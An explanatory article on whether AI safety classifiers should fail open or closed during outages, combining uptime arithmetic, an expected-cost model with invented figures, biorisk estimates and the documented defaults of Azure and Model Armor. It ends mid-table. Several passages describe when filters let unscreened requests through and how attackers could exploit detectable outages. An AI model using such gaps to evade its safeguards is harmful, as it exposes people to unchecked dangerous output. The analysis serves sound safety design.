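# Fail-open or fail-closed when AI safety filters go down: harm severity and uptime commitments

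## Fail-open and fail-closed defaults, and what an uptime guarantee promises

Companies that offer large language models to the public or to other businesses generally also run safety classifiers. These are separate models that check whether users' messages or the main model's responses fall into a category the provider prohibits, such as hate speech or help with weapons. Classifiers sometimes crash, slow down or lose their network connection. When that happens, the provider can answer requests without the check, which engineers call failing open, or refuse them until the check works again, which they call failing closed.

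*The Calculus of Service Availability* (Treynor, Dahlin et al., 2017), an article by Google engineers, illustrates the two terms with doors. An office exit that normally needs a badge fails open if it lets people out during a power cut, while a bank vault fails closed if it stays locked whenever its badge reader cannot reach the access database. In a software example from Google's guidance on resilient systems, a server that cannot load its list of access permissions defaults to "allow all" if it was built for reliability and "deny all" if it was built for security.

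An AI service's outage default is what happens to a request when the classifier returns no verdict. The word "safe" doesn't reliably indicate which default someone means. In its guidance, Google calls failing open "safe" and failing closed "secure", while Treynor and colleagues hold that either can be the safe strategy, depending on the context.

### The path of one request

When a user sends a question to a chat service, an input classifier can check it first. If the question passes, the main model begins to write, and an output classifier checks the answer before the user sees it or as it appears. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes this arrangement. Its output classifier stops many jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, and its input classifier blocks attempts to get around the output classifier. Microsoft's *Content filtering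 overview* describes the same pair of checks for the OpenAI models hosted on the Azure cloud.

Chat services usually send an answer piece by piece as the model produces it, which complicates the second check. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for language models that also reviews how large developers screen traffic, Anthropic's output classifier scores the reply token by token (a token is a word or part of one) and halts generation once the score crosses a threshold. If the classifier crashes halfway through, the user has already received the screened half of the answer. The service can then fail closed by cutting the reply off mid-sentence, or fail open by sending the rest unscreened.

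OpenAI's Safety Reasoner, a slower model that reasons about the content it assesses, sometimes runs asynchronously to keep delays short. In those cases the system sends the reply without waiting for a verdict, so if the check is down, the system in effect fails open, at least for that reply.

Some systems have more than two checks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) describes a cascade in which a lightweight classifier screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that uses more compute. A fault in the second classifier would affect few requests, but these would be the most likely to be harmful. Failing closed there would therefore block little traffic, while failing open would be more dangerous than the small share of traffic suggests.

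Agents, which carry out tasks by calling other software, add still more checks. Microsoft lists four places to scan an agent's work: the user's input, each tool call, each tool's response and the final output. A task with 20 tool calls could therefore pass through 42 checks. If each check timed out once in a thousand tries, independently of the rest, about 4% of such tasks would have at least one timeout, and a service that always failed closed would break them.

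A request that skips the classifier still goes to a main model with its own safety training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model's trained resistance to jailbreaks as one layer of protection and lists classifiers among the further safeguards in production. "Unscreened traffic" here means requests answered without the usual classifier check, though other protections may remain.

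### How a verdict goes missing

*PolicyGuard* (2026), a filter that stops confidential data from reaching AI coding assistants, has a short list of the ways this happens:

- the classifier does not respond in time (the standard limit is ten seconds);
- its reply arrives in a form the software cannot read;
- the request to it fails, for instance because of a network or login error;
- it returns a decision that the software does not recognise.

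These have ordinary causes. *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too* (2026), a post on the engineering blog tianpan.co, mentions servers that run out of memory, exhausted quotas and bad software releases. It also argues that teams often give the classifier only a fraction of the main model's capacity, so in a surge of traffic the classifier is overloaded first and begins to time out while the main model is still answering. Missing verdicts would then cluster in the busiest minutes of the month.

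Operators also choose the time limit for a verdict. Shortening it reduces how long users wait, but the outage default then applies more often because more slow verdicts count as missing.

Teams can also end up with a default by accident, as tianpan.co warns. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 496 places where 40 popular open-source agent programs call a language model. The programs checked something both before and after the call at 82% of these places, but enforced everything the task required at only 5.3%. Engineers at the payments company PayPal took more care, asking of every component in their gateway to outside models, "if this breaks, what happens to the request?" (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026, *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale*).

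### Missing verdicts and wrong verdicts

Even a working classifier blocks some harmless requests (false positives) and passes some harmful ones (false negatives). *Exstill* gives Anthropic's figures for both. In a test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks, 4.4% succeeded against the first version of the company's classifiers, compared with 86% without them. Over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later version refused 0.05% of harmless queries.

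Providers deal with wrong verdicts by retraining the classifier or moving its threshold, but neither helps when an outage leaves requests with no verdict. Wrong verdicts depend on what a request contains, while an outage removes the check from every request made during it. Even so, the two can block similar numbers of harmless requests. If a classifier were down 0.1% of the time and the service failed closed, then with steady traffic it would turn away one harmless request in a thousand, twice the false-positive rate Anthropic measured.

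Microsoft's service responds differently when its content filter blocks something than when the filter fails. A blocked prompt returns an error, and an answer stopped by the filter is labeled with that reason. If the filter is down or doesn't finish in time, the request completes unfiltered and returns the usual success code. The response includes an error message, but developers have to look for it.

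### Availability, SLAs and service credits

Availability is the percentage of time a service does its job. Engineers abbreviate it by counting nines: 99.9% is "three nines" and 99.99% is "four nines". AWS's *Availability*, part of Amazon's guidance for its cloud customers, equates three nines with 8 hours and 45 minutes of interruption a year and four nines with 52 minutes. A provider can also calculate availability by dividing the number of successful responses by the number of valid requests.

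A service-level agreement (SLA) is a contract term that promises a level of availability and sets the remedy if the provider misses it. The usual remedy is a service credit, a discount on the customer's bill. Microsoft's *How to read a service-level agreement (SLA)* mainly advises reading the definitions before the percentage, because the definitions determine which failures count. Customers generally have to claim credits, often within 30 to 60 days of the end of the billing month, and the credits do not cover lost revenue or lost customers.

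The arithmetic is simple. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so a promise of 99.9% allows 43.2 minutes of downtime. Now add a classifier that is also available 99.9% of the time, and a rule that the service refuses every request while the classifier is down. The classifier has become what AWS calls a hard dependency, a part whose failure is also the service's failure. For independent parts of this kind the availabilities multiply:

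0.999 × 0.999 = 0.998001

The service is now unavailable for 0.1999% of the month, or about 86 minutes. If the service fails open instead, the classifier is a soft dependency, so its failure no longer interrupts the service. The table extends the calculation to a service with separate input and output classifiers, each available 99.9% of the time.

| Arrangement | Minutes a month with no answers | Minutes a month with at least one check missing |
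|---|---|---|
| One classifier, fail closed | 86.4 | 0 |
| One classifier, fail open | 43.2 | 43.2 |
| Two classifiers, fail closed | 129.5 | 0 |
| Two classifiers, fail open | 43.2 | 86.3 |

The choice of default thus trades minutes of downtime for minutes of unfiltered service, almost one for one. A more reliable classifier reduces the number of minutes involved. Treynor and colleagues recommend that anything a service depends on should have one more nine of availability than the service. With a classifier at 99.99%, the one-classifier service that fails closed would have about 47.5 minutes of downtime. They list failing open as one way to compensate for a dependency that falls short of that standard.

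These figures are illustrative. Microsoft advises against multiplying SLA percentages to predict a system's availability, since services rarely fail independently and each contract has its own exclusions. A shared fault would lower the total downtime, because a minute when the model and classifier are both down counts only once. If their outages coincided completely, the service would lose 43.2 minutes under either default. Overload would increase the measured loss if the SLA counted requests instead of minutes. If the classifier's 43 minutes of downtime fell when traffic was twice the average, the outage would affect 0.2% of the month's requests but only 0.1% of its minutes.

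Microsoft's guide explains credits using an invented carrier-pigeon messaging company. Its customers get 10% off the month's bill if availability falls below 99.9% and 25% off if it falls below 99%. Under those terms, an AI provider with one classifier that failed closed would deliver 99.8% availability and owe a 10% credit to every customer who claimed it. If the classifier failed open, the provider would deliver 99.9% and owe nothing, even though it had answered for 43 minutes without a check, because an availability percentage doesn't measure whether answers were screened.

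A provider that failed closed could still meet its uptime guarantee, depending on how the contract defines downtime. The pigeon contract counts a period as downtime only if every attempt produces an error or no response, so a period of refusals phrased as normal replies might not count.

### What the classifier was there to stop

How much 43 unscreened minutes matter depends on the type of harm. The mildest type is low-severity toxicity, which is insulting or offensive text whose harm is small, local and mostly reversible. Microsoft grades the severity of content from safe to high, and its example of low-severity hateful text is "I hate you! You are so stupid." An answer like that may upset the reader and embarrass the company whose product displayed it.

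Catastrophic misuse, at the other end, means using a model to help cause mass casualties, for example by asking it how to make a biological weapon. Developers regard this as a present risk. OpenAI treats all three models in the GPT-5.6 family as having High capability in biological and chemical risk under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for managing dangerous capabilities (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026).

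The harm from an insult is roughly comparable to the good from an ordinary answer, so a provider can reasonably weigh the two by counting requests. Counting requests is a poor way to weigh the harm from a weapon, because that harm is far greater than the value of any single answer. Yet an overloaded server or a faulty release can disable the checks for both insults and weapons at once.

### The positions

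Four answers to the problem recur in the literature and in product documentation.

People who favor failing open argue that the classifier is an auxiliary part, and that its faults should not make an otherwise working model unavailable.

Those who favor failing closed start from the harm a missed detection can do. *PolicyGuard* blocks on every kind of error because leaked data cannot be recalled, while a false alarm only inconveniences a programmer. Sasidharan and colleagues argue that a rule that silently stops applying during an outage is not a rule at all. PayPal's gateway accordingly withholds a request when its data-protection check cannot finish, but lets traffic continue when only its metrics service is down.

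A third group would set the default by severity. *Implementing AI Guardrails*, a guide from the software company Splunk, recommends failing closed for safety-critical checks and failing open for lesser ones, such as tone adjustments. The provider then has to decide which checks are critical and build them so that each can fail open or closed independently.

The last position lets the customer decide. Cisco's *Fail modes* documents DefenseClaw, a security product with one setting for when a checking service returns an unusable reply and another for when the service can't be reached. A hospital and a games company could set the same product differently.

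## Comparing the expected cost of the two defaults

Failing open and failing closed both cost something, and an expected-cost comparison puts the two costs in the same units. It needs four numbers for each category of harm:

- q is the share of requests that are harmful.
- r is the share of those harmful requests that other safeguards, such as the main model's own training, would miss.
- H is the expected harm, in dollars, of one delivered harmful answer.
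- v is the value lost when the service refuses one ordinary request.

Suppose a request arrives while the classifier is down. If the service fails open, there is a probability q that the request is harmful and a probability r that a harmful request gets through, and each one that gets through does harm H on average. The expected cost is q × r × H. If the service fails closed, it loses v on every ordinary request. Ordinary requests make up 1 − q of the total, which is so close to all of them that the expected cost is about v. Failing closed is therefore cheaper when q × r × H is greater than v, which rearranges to:

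H > v / (q × r)

The right-hand side is the break-even harm, the expected harm per delivered harmful answer at which the two defaults have the same expected cost. The classifier's error rate does not affect it, because a service that fails closed refuses every request, including harmful ones that a working classifier would have let through. The value lost, v, is usually less than the value of the answer, since someone who can try again in five minutes or ask a competing service loses only a little time.

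*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar rule in medicine for deciding whether to treat a patient who may be ill when no further test is available. The doctor should treat if the probability of disease exceeds the harm of treating a healthy patient divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit of treating a sick one. With refusal in place of treatment, the service should fail closed if q exceeds v / (v + r × H). The rule above approximates this one by rounding 1 − q up to 1.

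US regulators use the same reasoning when they cannot put a price on a rule's benefits. Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, defends this "breakeven analysis", in which regulators estimate how high the benefits would have to be to justify the costs. In one of his examples, the Department of Transportation estimated that requiring rear-view cameras in new cars would cost $546 million to $620 million, and put the benefits it could price at $265 million to $396 million. It went ahead with the rule, citing benefits it could not price, such as sparing parents the anguish of having run over their own child. In a breakeven analysis, the department would judge whether those benefits were worth the gap of $200 million or so.

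### Two worked cases

The inputs in this table are invented, to show how the formula behaves.

| | Low-severity toxicity | Catastrophic misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful share of requests (q) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Share that other safeguards miss (r) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Expected harm per delivered answer (H) | $1 | $1 million |
| Value lost per refusal (v) | $0.05 | $0.05 |
| Cost per request of failing open | $0.0002 | $0.05 |
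| Cost per request of failing closed | $0.05 | $0.05 |
| Break-even harm | $250 | $1 million |

For toxicity, failing closed costs 250 times as much as failing open. Failing closed would be cheaper only if an offensive answer did more than $250 of harm on average. If the harm stayed at $1, more than one request in five would have to be toxic, which is the threshold given by the medical version of the rule.

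For catastrophic misuse, H combines a one-in-a-million chance that an answer leads to disaster with damage of $1 trillion. Harmful requests are 10,000 times rarer here than in the toxicity case, yet failing open costs 5 cents a request, exactly the same as failing closed. Because the two defaults tie, a tenfold change in any one input settles the matter. (The exception is r, which is a share and cannot rise above 1, but doubling it is enough.)

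| Change to the catastrophic case | Failing open | Failing closed | Cheaper default |
|---|---|---|---|
| q rises to 1 in 1 million | $0.50 | $0.05 | Fail closed |
| q falls to 1 in 100 million | $0.005 | $0.05 | Fail open |
| r rises to 1 | $0.10 | $0.05 | Fail closed |
| r falls to 0.05 | $0.005 | $0.05 | Fail open |
| H rises to $10 million | $0.50 | $0.05 | Fail closed |
| H falls to $100,000 | $0.005 | $0.05 | Fail open |
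| v rises to $0.50 | $0.05 | $0.50 | Fail open |
| v falls to $0.005 | $0.05 | $0.005 | Fail closed |

The toxicity result is much more robust. If toxic requests were ten times as common, failing closed would still have 25 times the expected cost of failing open. The result would reverse if, for example, toxic requests were ten times as common, each did ten times the harm, and the other safeguards missed more than half of them.

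### Traffic and the length of the outage

The rule does not include traffic volume or outage length. If N requests arrive while the classifier is down, the expected cost is N × q × r × H for failing open and N × v for failing closed, so N cancels when the two are compared. On this reasoning, the default should not depend on whether the service is small or huge, or whether the outage lasts ten seconds or ten hours.

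The amount at stake still depends on message volume. ChatGPT received about 29,000 messages a second in mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. At that rate, about 75 million messages would arrive during the 43.2 minutes of downtime a month that a 99.9% availability promise allows. With the invented toxicity inputs, failing open would cost about $15,000 and failing closed about $3.8 million. With the catastrophic inputs, either default would cost about $3.8 million. In seven or eight of the messages, users would be seeking help with mass-casualty harm, and about four of them would get it if the system failed open.

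The cancellation depends on q staying constant, and attackers can change q. A noticeable outage may attract people who have been waiting for one. Anyone who reads Microsoft's error message, for instance, knows the filter is down. Suppose word takes ten minutes to spread and q then rises tenfold. In the catastrophic case, failing open would cost 5 cents a request for the first ten minutes and 50 cents after that, or about 40 cents on average over a 43-minute outage. The length of the outage would then matter a great deal. Attackers who watch for outages are probably also more capable than the average person who asks about weapons, in which case H would rise too.

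Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, makes a similar allowance in modeling epidemics started by individuals or very small groups. If AI made the laboratory work easier, more people might try to start an epidemic, so Righetti doubles the share of science and engineering graduates who would try in a given year, from 0.03 to 0.06 per million. Righetti warns that ignoring such interactions could mean greatly underestimating the total risk.

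Costs that rise in steps also prevent the cancellation. A user who retries after 30 seconds loses almost nothing, while one locked out all afternoon may miss a deadline, so v grows as the outage goes on. Service credits jump at the thresholds in the contract, so a single extra minute of refusals can be expensive.

Harm can also increase in steps. Righetti's threshold for dangerous laboratory coaching involves a trial in which graduates have three months to complete a virus protocol. Forty-three unscreened minutes would give little help to someone who needs months of coaching, but a single answer in that time could supply the one piece of information that someone else lacks.

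### How well anyone can estimate H

No one has yet caused an epidemic through a deliberate attack of the kind Righetti models, so H has to come from models and expert judgment. Righetti estimates that the annual chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.05% if AI systems could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning of an attack and nobody added further safeguards. This increase would mean about 12,000 more expected deaths a year, which Righetti values at roughly $100 billion.

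Righetti does not convert this into a cost per request, but a rough conversion is possible. ChatGPT handles 2.5 billion messages a day, or about 900 billion a year. Dividing $100 billion by that number gives about 11 cents per message, around twice the invented value of v. This estimate assigns the whole risk to one service and assumes capabilities that Righetti treats as hypothetical.

Another forecast gives a lower estimate. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 survey of 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters, asked about the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached certain capabilities. At Righetti's value per life, the increase is an expected loss of about $10.5 billion a year, or just over a cent a message. That is below 5 cents, while the previous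 estimate is above it. But such an epidemic could kill far more than 100,000 people, so this figure is closer to a minimum than a best guess.

The uncertainty within each estimate is larger still. Righetti's 90% range for deaths in the coaching scenario, including those that would occur without AI, is 1,200 to 305,000 a year, equivalent to about one cent to almost three dollars a message. When 11 experts and forecasters reviewed the model, their median high estimate was about 10 times their median low estimate for the number of capable people, 100 times for the chance of an epidemic and 1,000 times for expected deaths. In the catastrophic case, a tenfold change was enough to determine which default had the lower expected cost.

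Expert estimates may also be too high. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result of a trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks used in reconstructing a virus. The median prediction was that 27% of novices with access to language models would complete the three core tasks. In the trial, 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet, and the difference was not statistically significant. After learning this, 65 of the forecasters answered again, and their median estimate of the probability of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The trial used models available in the summer of 2025, so it does not show how much later models can help.

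For very small probabilities, though, mistakes tend to make the estimate too low. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the event that the argument is sound, then:

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

A report might put the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is one chance in a thousand that the report contains a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it does, the overall probability is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

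The same correction would determine which default costs less in the catastrophic case. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the analysis behind the one-in-a-million figure is wrong, and that if it is wrong, the chance of disaster per answer is one in a thousand. The overall chance is then about 11 in a million, which raises the expected cost of failing open from 5 cents a request to 55 cents.

One objection is that an error in the analysis could just as easily mean the true probability is lower than estimated. Ord and colleagues accept this for ordinary risks, but reply that when an estimate is extremely low, almost any other value is higher. A harder problem is that the correction requires guessing the chance of disaster if the analysis is wrong, and that guess is no more reliable than the original estimate. Ord and colleagues recommend adding independent arguments, since two are less likely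 to both be wrong than one is to be wrong alone.

### Deciding with a wide range

A provider cannot wait for better numbers, because the service has to do something with each request. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on public risk assessment, argues that for AI in general there is no alternative to rough, contested probabilities when doing nothing is itself one of the options. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to draw on either.

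Sunstein advises agencies to look for bounds in such cases. An agency should act if even a low estimate of the benefit exceeds the cost, and should not act if even a high estimate falls short. This works well for toxicity, where hardly anyone would put the average harm of a rude answer near $250. It does not settle the catastrophic case, because plausible values lie both above and below the break-even point. There Sunstein would have the agency give a conditional justification, which states what would have to be true for the policy to be worthwhile. With the other inputs fixed, failing closed is justified if more than one delivered answer in a million leads to a trillion-dollar disaster, a claim people can at least debate directly.

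Farber (2014), in *Breaking Bad?*, a reply to Sunstein, worries that people using break-even analysis will ask only whether the harm is more likely than not to exceed the break-even point. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 90% chance that H is $100,000 and a 10% chance that it is $20 million. H is then very probably below the $1 million break-even point, but its expected value is about $2.1 million, so failing closed is cheaper on average.

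Extreme events can greatly affect an average. Most of the sources Righetti compares imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. Excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers the averages to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

Farber also notes that officials who approve risky projects for years without an accident come to treat the risk as negligible. An AI provider could easily do the same. With the invented catastrophic inputs and ChatGPT's traffic, a provider that failed open for 43 minutes every month would cause a disaster about once in 22,000 years. Several years without a disaster would therefore give almost no evidence about whether H was $1 million or $100 million.

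One alternative Farber discusses is a reliability constraint, which keeps the chance of a specified bad outcome below a fixed level. For example, a provider could cap the expected number of unscreened answers about weapons each year without putting a price on a refusal. Another method takes a weighted average of the best and worst estimates. If the range is one cent to three dollars a message, giving the worst estimate a weight of just 2% raises the cost of failing open above 5 cents. The result depends heavily on the weight, which is a judgment about how cautious to be.

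### Whether expected cost is the right measure

Even with perfect estimates, the two defaults can have equal expected costs but very different risks. In the 43-minute outage above, failing closed loses $3.8 million for certain. Failing open most likely loses nothing, but it has about a 1 in 266,000 chance of losing $1 trillion.

A risk-averse provider would prefer the certain loss, as people do when they buy insurance. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* applies this reasoning to the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle collider in New York State. Physicists had calculated an upper bound on the chance that it would destroy the world, and at that bound the expected number of deaths was 120. The paper argues that no government would have authorized an experiment certain to kill 120 people, and that a risk of global catastrophe with the same expected death toll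 is at least as unacceptable.

Irreversibility is a further reason for caution, and it is why *PolicyGuard* blocks on every error. A provider can account for it by multiplying H by a weight, much as Djulbegovic and colleagues let patients count a treatment's harms more or less heavily than those of the disease. Failing closed becomes the better default at any weight above 1 in the catastrophic case, but only at weights above 250 in the toxicity case.

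Some people reject a catastrophic gamble at any odds. *Risk Aversion and Catastrophic Risks* (2016) reports experiments in which researchers offered subjects a reward for taking a pill from a pile in which one pill was deadly. Some refused no matter how large the pile was. Standard expected-utility theory cannot explain this, because it implies that everyone would accept if the probability of death were small enough. A provider with the same attitude would always fail closed, but it would also have to switch the model off when the classifier was working, because even a working classifier misses some jailbreaks.

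The opposite worry is that huge losses will outweigh everything else. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) objects that maximizing expected value can require people to give up a great deal of good in the present for a 10⁻³⁰ chance of an astronomical payoff. It argues that such long shots are permissible but not obligatory, and proposes a rule based on stochastic dominance instead. One option dominates another if its chance of reaching or exceeding each possible level of outcome is at least as high, and strictly higher for some level. Taken on their own, neither outage default dominates the other in the catastrophic case, because failing open gives a better chance of losing nothing while failing closed gives a better chance of avoiding the trillion-dollar loss, so the rule would allow either.

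*Big Bang, Low Bar* replies to a version of this worry known as Pascal's mugging, in which someone demands a sacrifice by threatening an enormous but very improbable harm. It concedes the general point but argues that the proposed probabilities of AI disaster are far from tiny. For outages, the provider is choosing a policy for all its traffic, so the relevant figure is the chance of catastrophe over a year of monthly outages, which is about 1 in 22,000 with the invented inputs. The chance that any one request leads to catastrophe is about 5 in 100 trillion, which is small enough to resemble Pascal's mugging. Governments spend large sums assessing the risk of a large asteroid impact, even though Ord and colleagues put it at about one in a billion a year.

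The size of the possible loss doesn't settle the question by itself, because what society gives up by removing the risk has to count too. In *Addressing Catastrophic Risks*, Viscusi and Zeckhauser accept that catastrophes are hard to predict and can be far worse than anything seen before, but argue that eliminating a source of catastrophe, for example by banning deepwater drilling, is often undesirable.

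### When the refusal does the damage

Setting v at a flat 5 cents treats every refusal as a minor nuisance, but a few users may be relying on the service for something urgent. Suppose that one refusal in 100,000 does $10,000 of harm, perhaps because someone does not learn in time that a symptom is dangerous. That adds 10 cents to v, bringing it to 15 cents, and raises the break-even harm for catastrophic misuse from $1 million to $3 million. Failing open is then the cheaper default, even though the estimates about weapons have not changed. Including rare disasters on only one side of the comparison biases the result.

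A robot that refuses every command may keep pressing against someone. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for checking the commands that a language model sends to a robot, rejects ordinary actions whenever the check fails, but allows a small set of emergency actions under a separate policy. These include stopping, releasing dangerous force, returning to a safe position and asking a person for help. A chat service could similarly keep prewritten emergency advice and phone numbers available while refusing everything else. This would bring v back down without letting the model answer unscreened.

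## The case for failing open

People who favor failing open argue that almost everyone who sends a request during a filter outage wants something harmless, and that the outage will probably end soon. The model still refuses many harmful requests without the filter, and the provider can look for abuse afterwards. Failing closed turns away every user.

Failing closed can refuse thousands of harmless requests for each offensive answer it prevents. Suppose, using the invented toxicity inputs from the cost comparison, that a million requests arrive during an outage. About 1,000 are toxic, and the model's own training stops 800 of those, so failing open delivers 200 offensive answers. Failing closed prevents those 200 but also refuses 999,000 harmless requests, or about 5,000 for each offensive answer. No provider would launch a classifier with that ratio of false alarms to correct detections.

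Some customers already accept weaker filtering in exchange for uninterrupted use, even while their filter is working. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes a service that screens language model prompts and responses, with a setting for how confident it must be before it flags something. For applications that put uninterrupted use first, Google recommends the "high" setting, which flags only near-certain violations and so misses more of the rest. Failing open goes much further because it lets everything through, including the blatant content that the high setting would catch.

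### How long outages last

OpenAI's status notices for its Moderation API, a classifier that developers can call to check text for harmful content, give some idea of how long such services stay broken. *Increased error rates in Moderation API and DALL·E API* (2025) records a fault that OpenAI resolved in 48 minutes. Another, in April 2026, lasted 73 minutes and eased after OpenAI added capacity, according to *Elevated error rates and latency for Moderation API* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's notice on the outage-tracking site Pingoru. But OpenAI's *Elevated errors for Moderation API* (2025) describes a partial outage that lasted about 36 hours.

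All three notices report raised error rates, not a complete stop, so many calls presumably still returned a verdict and others might have succeeded on a retry. The incidents total about 38 hours, and the longest accounts for 95% of that. Three incidents are too few to establish a pattern, but if they are typical, most outages are short and most unscreened time comes from the rare long ones. Expecting an outage to end soon is therefore a reasonable argument for failing open in the first hour, but a weak one by the twentieth.

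### Stopping everyone at once

On February 27, 2026, a faulty configuration change reduced the capacity of a safety filtering service that supports all of Google's Gemini models. For 1 hour and 58 minutes, more customer requests to Gemini through Google's cloud failed with "overloaded" or "unavailable" errors. Pingoru's *Vertex AI Gemini API customers experienced increased error rates* (2026) reproduces Google's incident report, which lists affected versions from Gemini 2.0 to previews of Gemini 3. The fault also affected Dialogflow CX, which companies use to build customer-service chatbots, and Agent Assist, which helps call-center staff.

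Google describes an accident and does not say that it had chosen to fail closed, but the incident shows how widely a fault can spread when every model depends on one filter. Customers whose requests to one Gemini model were failing could not avoid the problem by switching to another, so each refusal was probably more disruptive than if only one model had gone down. But if the service had failed open, all those models could have sent out unfiltered answers for two hours.

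Failing closed also gives anyone who can break the classifier the power to stop the whole service.

### The safeguards that remain

Advocates of failing open point out that a classifier outage doesn't change the main model's own safety training. A developer asking for help on a Microsoft forum had turned off all the content filters but was still getting refusals (Yoshioka, 2025). The prompt was the Japanese word for dorayaki, a pancake filled with bean paste, and a slightly different spelling went through. The refusals probably came from the model itself, which suggests that its training keeps working without the filters but doesn't reliably distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

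Providers may also have other filters. Google Cloud says Gemini has filters that customers cannot adjust, which block child sexual abuse material and personal information in the model's output. Its adjustable filters, for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content, are off unless the customer turns them on. A customer who never turned them on has less protection left when another filter fails than the phrase "layered defense" implies.

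How much the remaining safeguards help depends on who is asking. Most people who ask for something harmful probably just type the request, and a well-trained model can often recognize it and refuse. People who prepare a jailbreak are harder to stop. In Anthropic's 2025 test with synthetic jailbreaks, the model's own training stopped only about one in seven, though newer models may do better. If r, the share of harmful requests that other safeguards miss, were 0.86 in the catastrophic case, as in that test, instead of the invented 0.5, failing open would cost 8.6 cents a request, compared with 5 cents for failing closed.

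The argument that other safeguards remain is therefore much stronger for insults than for weapons, because someone who wants to make a weapon is more likely to spend a week working out how to get around them.

### Looking for abuse afterwards

A provider can also review traffic after an outage and act against people who abused the service. Microsoft looks for patterns in how each customer uses the OpenAI models on Azure, including how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether repeated jailbreak attempts suggest intent. AI reviewers, and sometimes Microsoft employees, then examine a sample of the suspicious material. Once Microsoft confirms abuse, it emails the customer, and it may suspend the account if the customer doesn't fix the problem. Such a system is likely to catch a customer who produces hateful material every day for months, even if the filter was down for one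 afternoon.

For some of the strongest models, a provider could go further and run the missed check later. Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, a guide to its abuse monitoring, covers other companies' models that customers can use through Google. For all versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable and Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT Astra, Google normally logs every prompt and response for up to 30 days and analyzes the logs with tools that include safety classifiers. If a filter failed open, these requests would therefore still be screened later.

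Google keeps much less for its own ordinary models. It may log prompts if an automated classifier detects suspicious activity, so an outage that also disabled that classifier could leave nothing to review. Microsoft's search for patterns also relies partly on classifier results. Microsoft also lets approved customers opt out of storage and human review, and some model developers let approved projects on Google's cloud avoid retention.

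Late review works best when harm builds up through repetition. It can lead to a closed account or a call to the police, but it cannot take back an answer someone has already read.

### Azure's documented default

Microsoft and Google both document that they let requests through when their filters fail. As of April 2026, when Azure's filter is down or too slow, Microsoft returns the unfiltered answer with HTTP 200, the standard success code.

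The only sign that filtering failed is in the response's content_filter_results field, which contains an error object with the code content_filter_error and the message "The contents are not filtered". In Microsoft's example, the field that records why the answer ended holds an ordinary value, as it would if the filter had found nothing wrong. Microsoft advises developers to check for the error object, but a program that checks only the status code and the text will treat the unfiltered answer as a normal one.

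Microsoft gives no reason for the rule in its overview, and the rule seems inconsistent with its policy on deliberately disabling filters. For OpenAI models, only customers Microsoft has approved may turn filters off, but during an outage, customers without approval also get unfiltered answers. An advocate of failing open could reply that approval is for customers who want to work without filters permanently, and that an unintended, hour-long fault is different.

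### Model Armor's documented default

Google's rule concerns Model Armor when a customer connects it to Gemini on the company's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. As of October 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the platform skips screening and continues with the request in three situations:

- Model Armor isn't available in a region where the platform operates;
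- Model Armor is temporarily unreachable;
- an error occurs within Model Armor.

Google says it built the integration for high availability during connection failures, and acknowledges that this can occasionally expose unscreened prompts or responses. This can happen even in "inspect and block" mode, which normally stops anything that violates the customer's policy.

That mode still reports configuration errors, such as a missing permission or an exhausted quota. A request also fails if the platform sends it to a region without the Model Armor template (a saved set of filter settings) specified in the request. Google doesn't explain why it treats these errors differently, but the distinction is sensible because a connection failure usually ends without the customer doing anything, while a missing permission lasts until someone fixes it. Skipping the check in the meantime could leave an application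 unscreened for months.

The argument that outages are short doesn't apply to the first situation on the list, where Model Armor isn't available in a region. It may remain unavailable there, so an application in that region could run unscreened indefinitely.

Whether another filter remains when Model Armor fails depends on how the customer set it up. If a request names a template, the platform doesn't apply its own adjustable safety filters to that request, and Google Cloud doesn't say whether they return when Model Armor is unreachable. If the customer uses "floor settings", which set a minimum standard for a whole project, the platform's filters can run alongside Model Armor, and the stricter result applies. One filter would then presumably keep working if the other failed.

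### What the two filters cover

Azure's main filter covers hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and other classifiers look for prompt attacks, which are attempts to make a model break its rules. Model Armor covers hate speech, harassment, sexual content, dangerous content, violence, child sexual abuse material and prompt attacks, but has no separate category for self-harm. Neither company makes an exception to its outage rule for the most serious material. Google does not let customers turn off Model Armor's filter for child sexual abuse material, but that filter does not check requests that skip Model Armor.

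Each category runs from mild to grave, as Microsoft's definitions show:

| Category | Examples of low severity | Examples of high severity |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | General insults | Calls for violence against a group |
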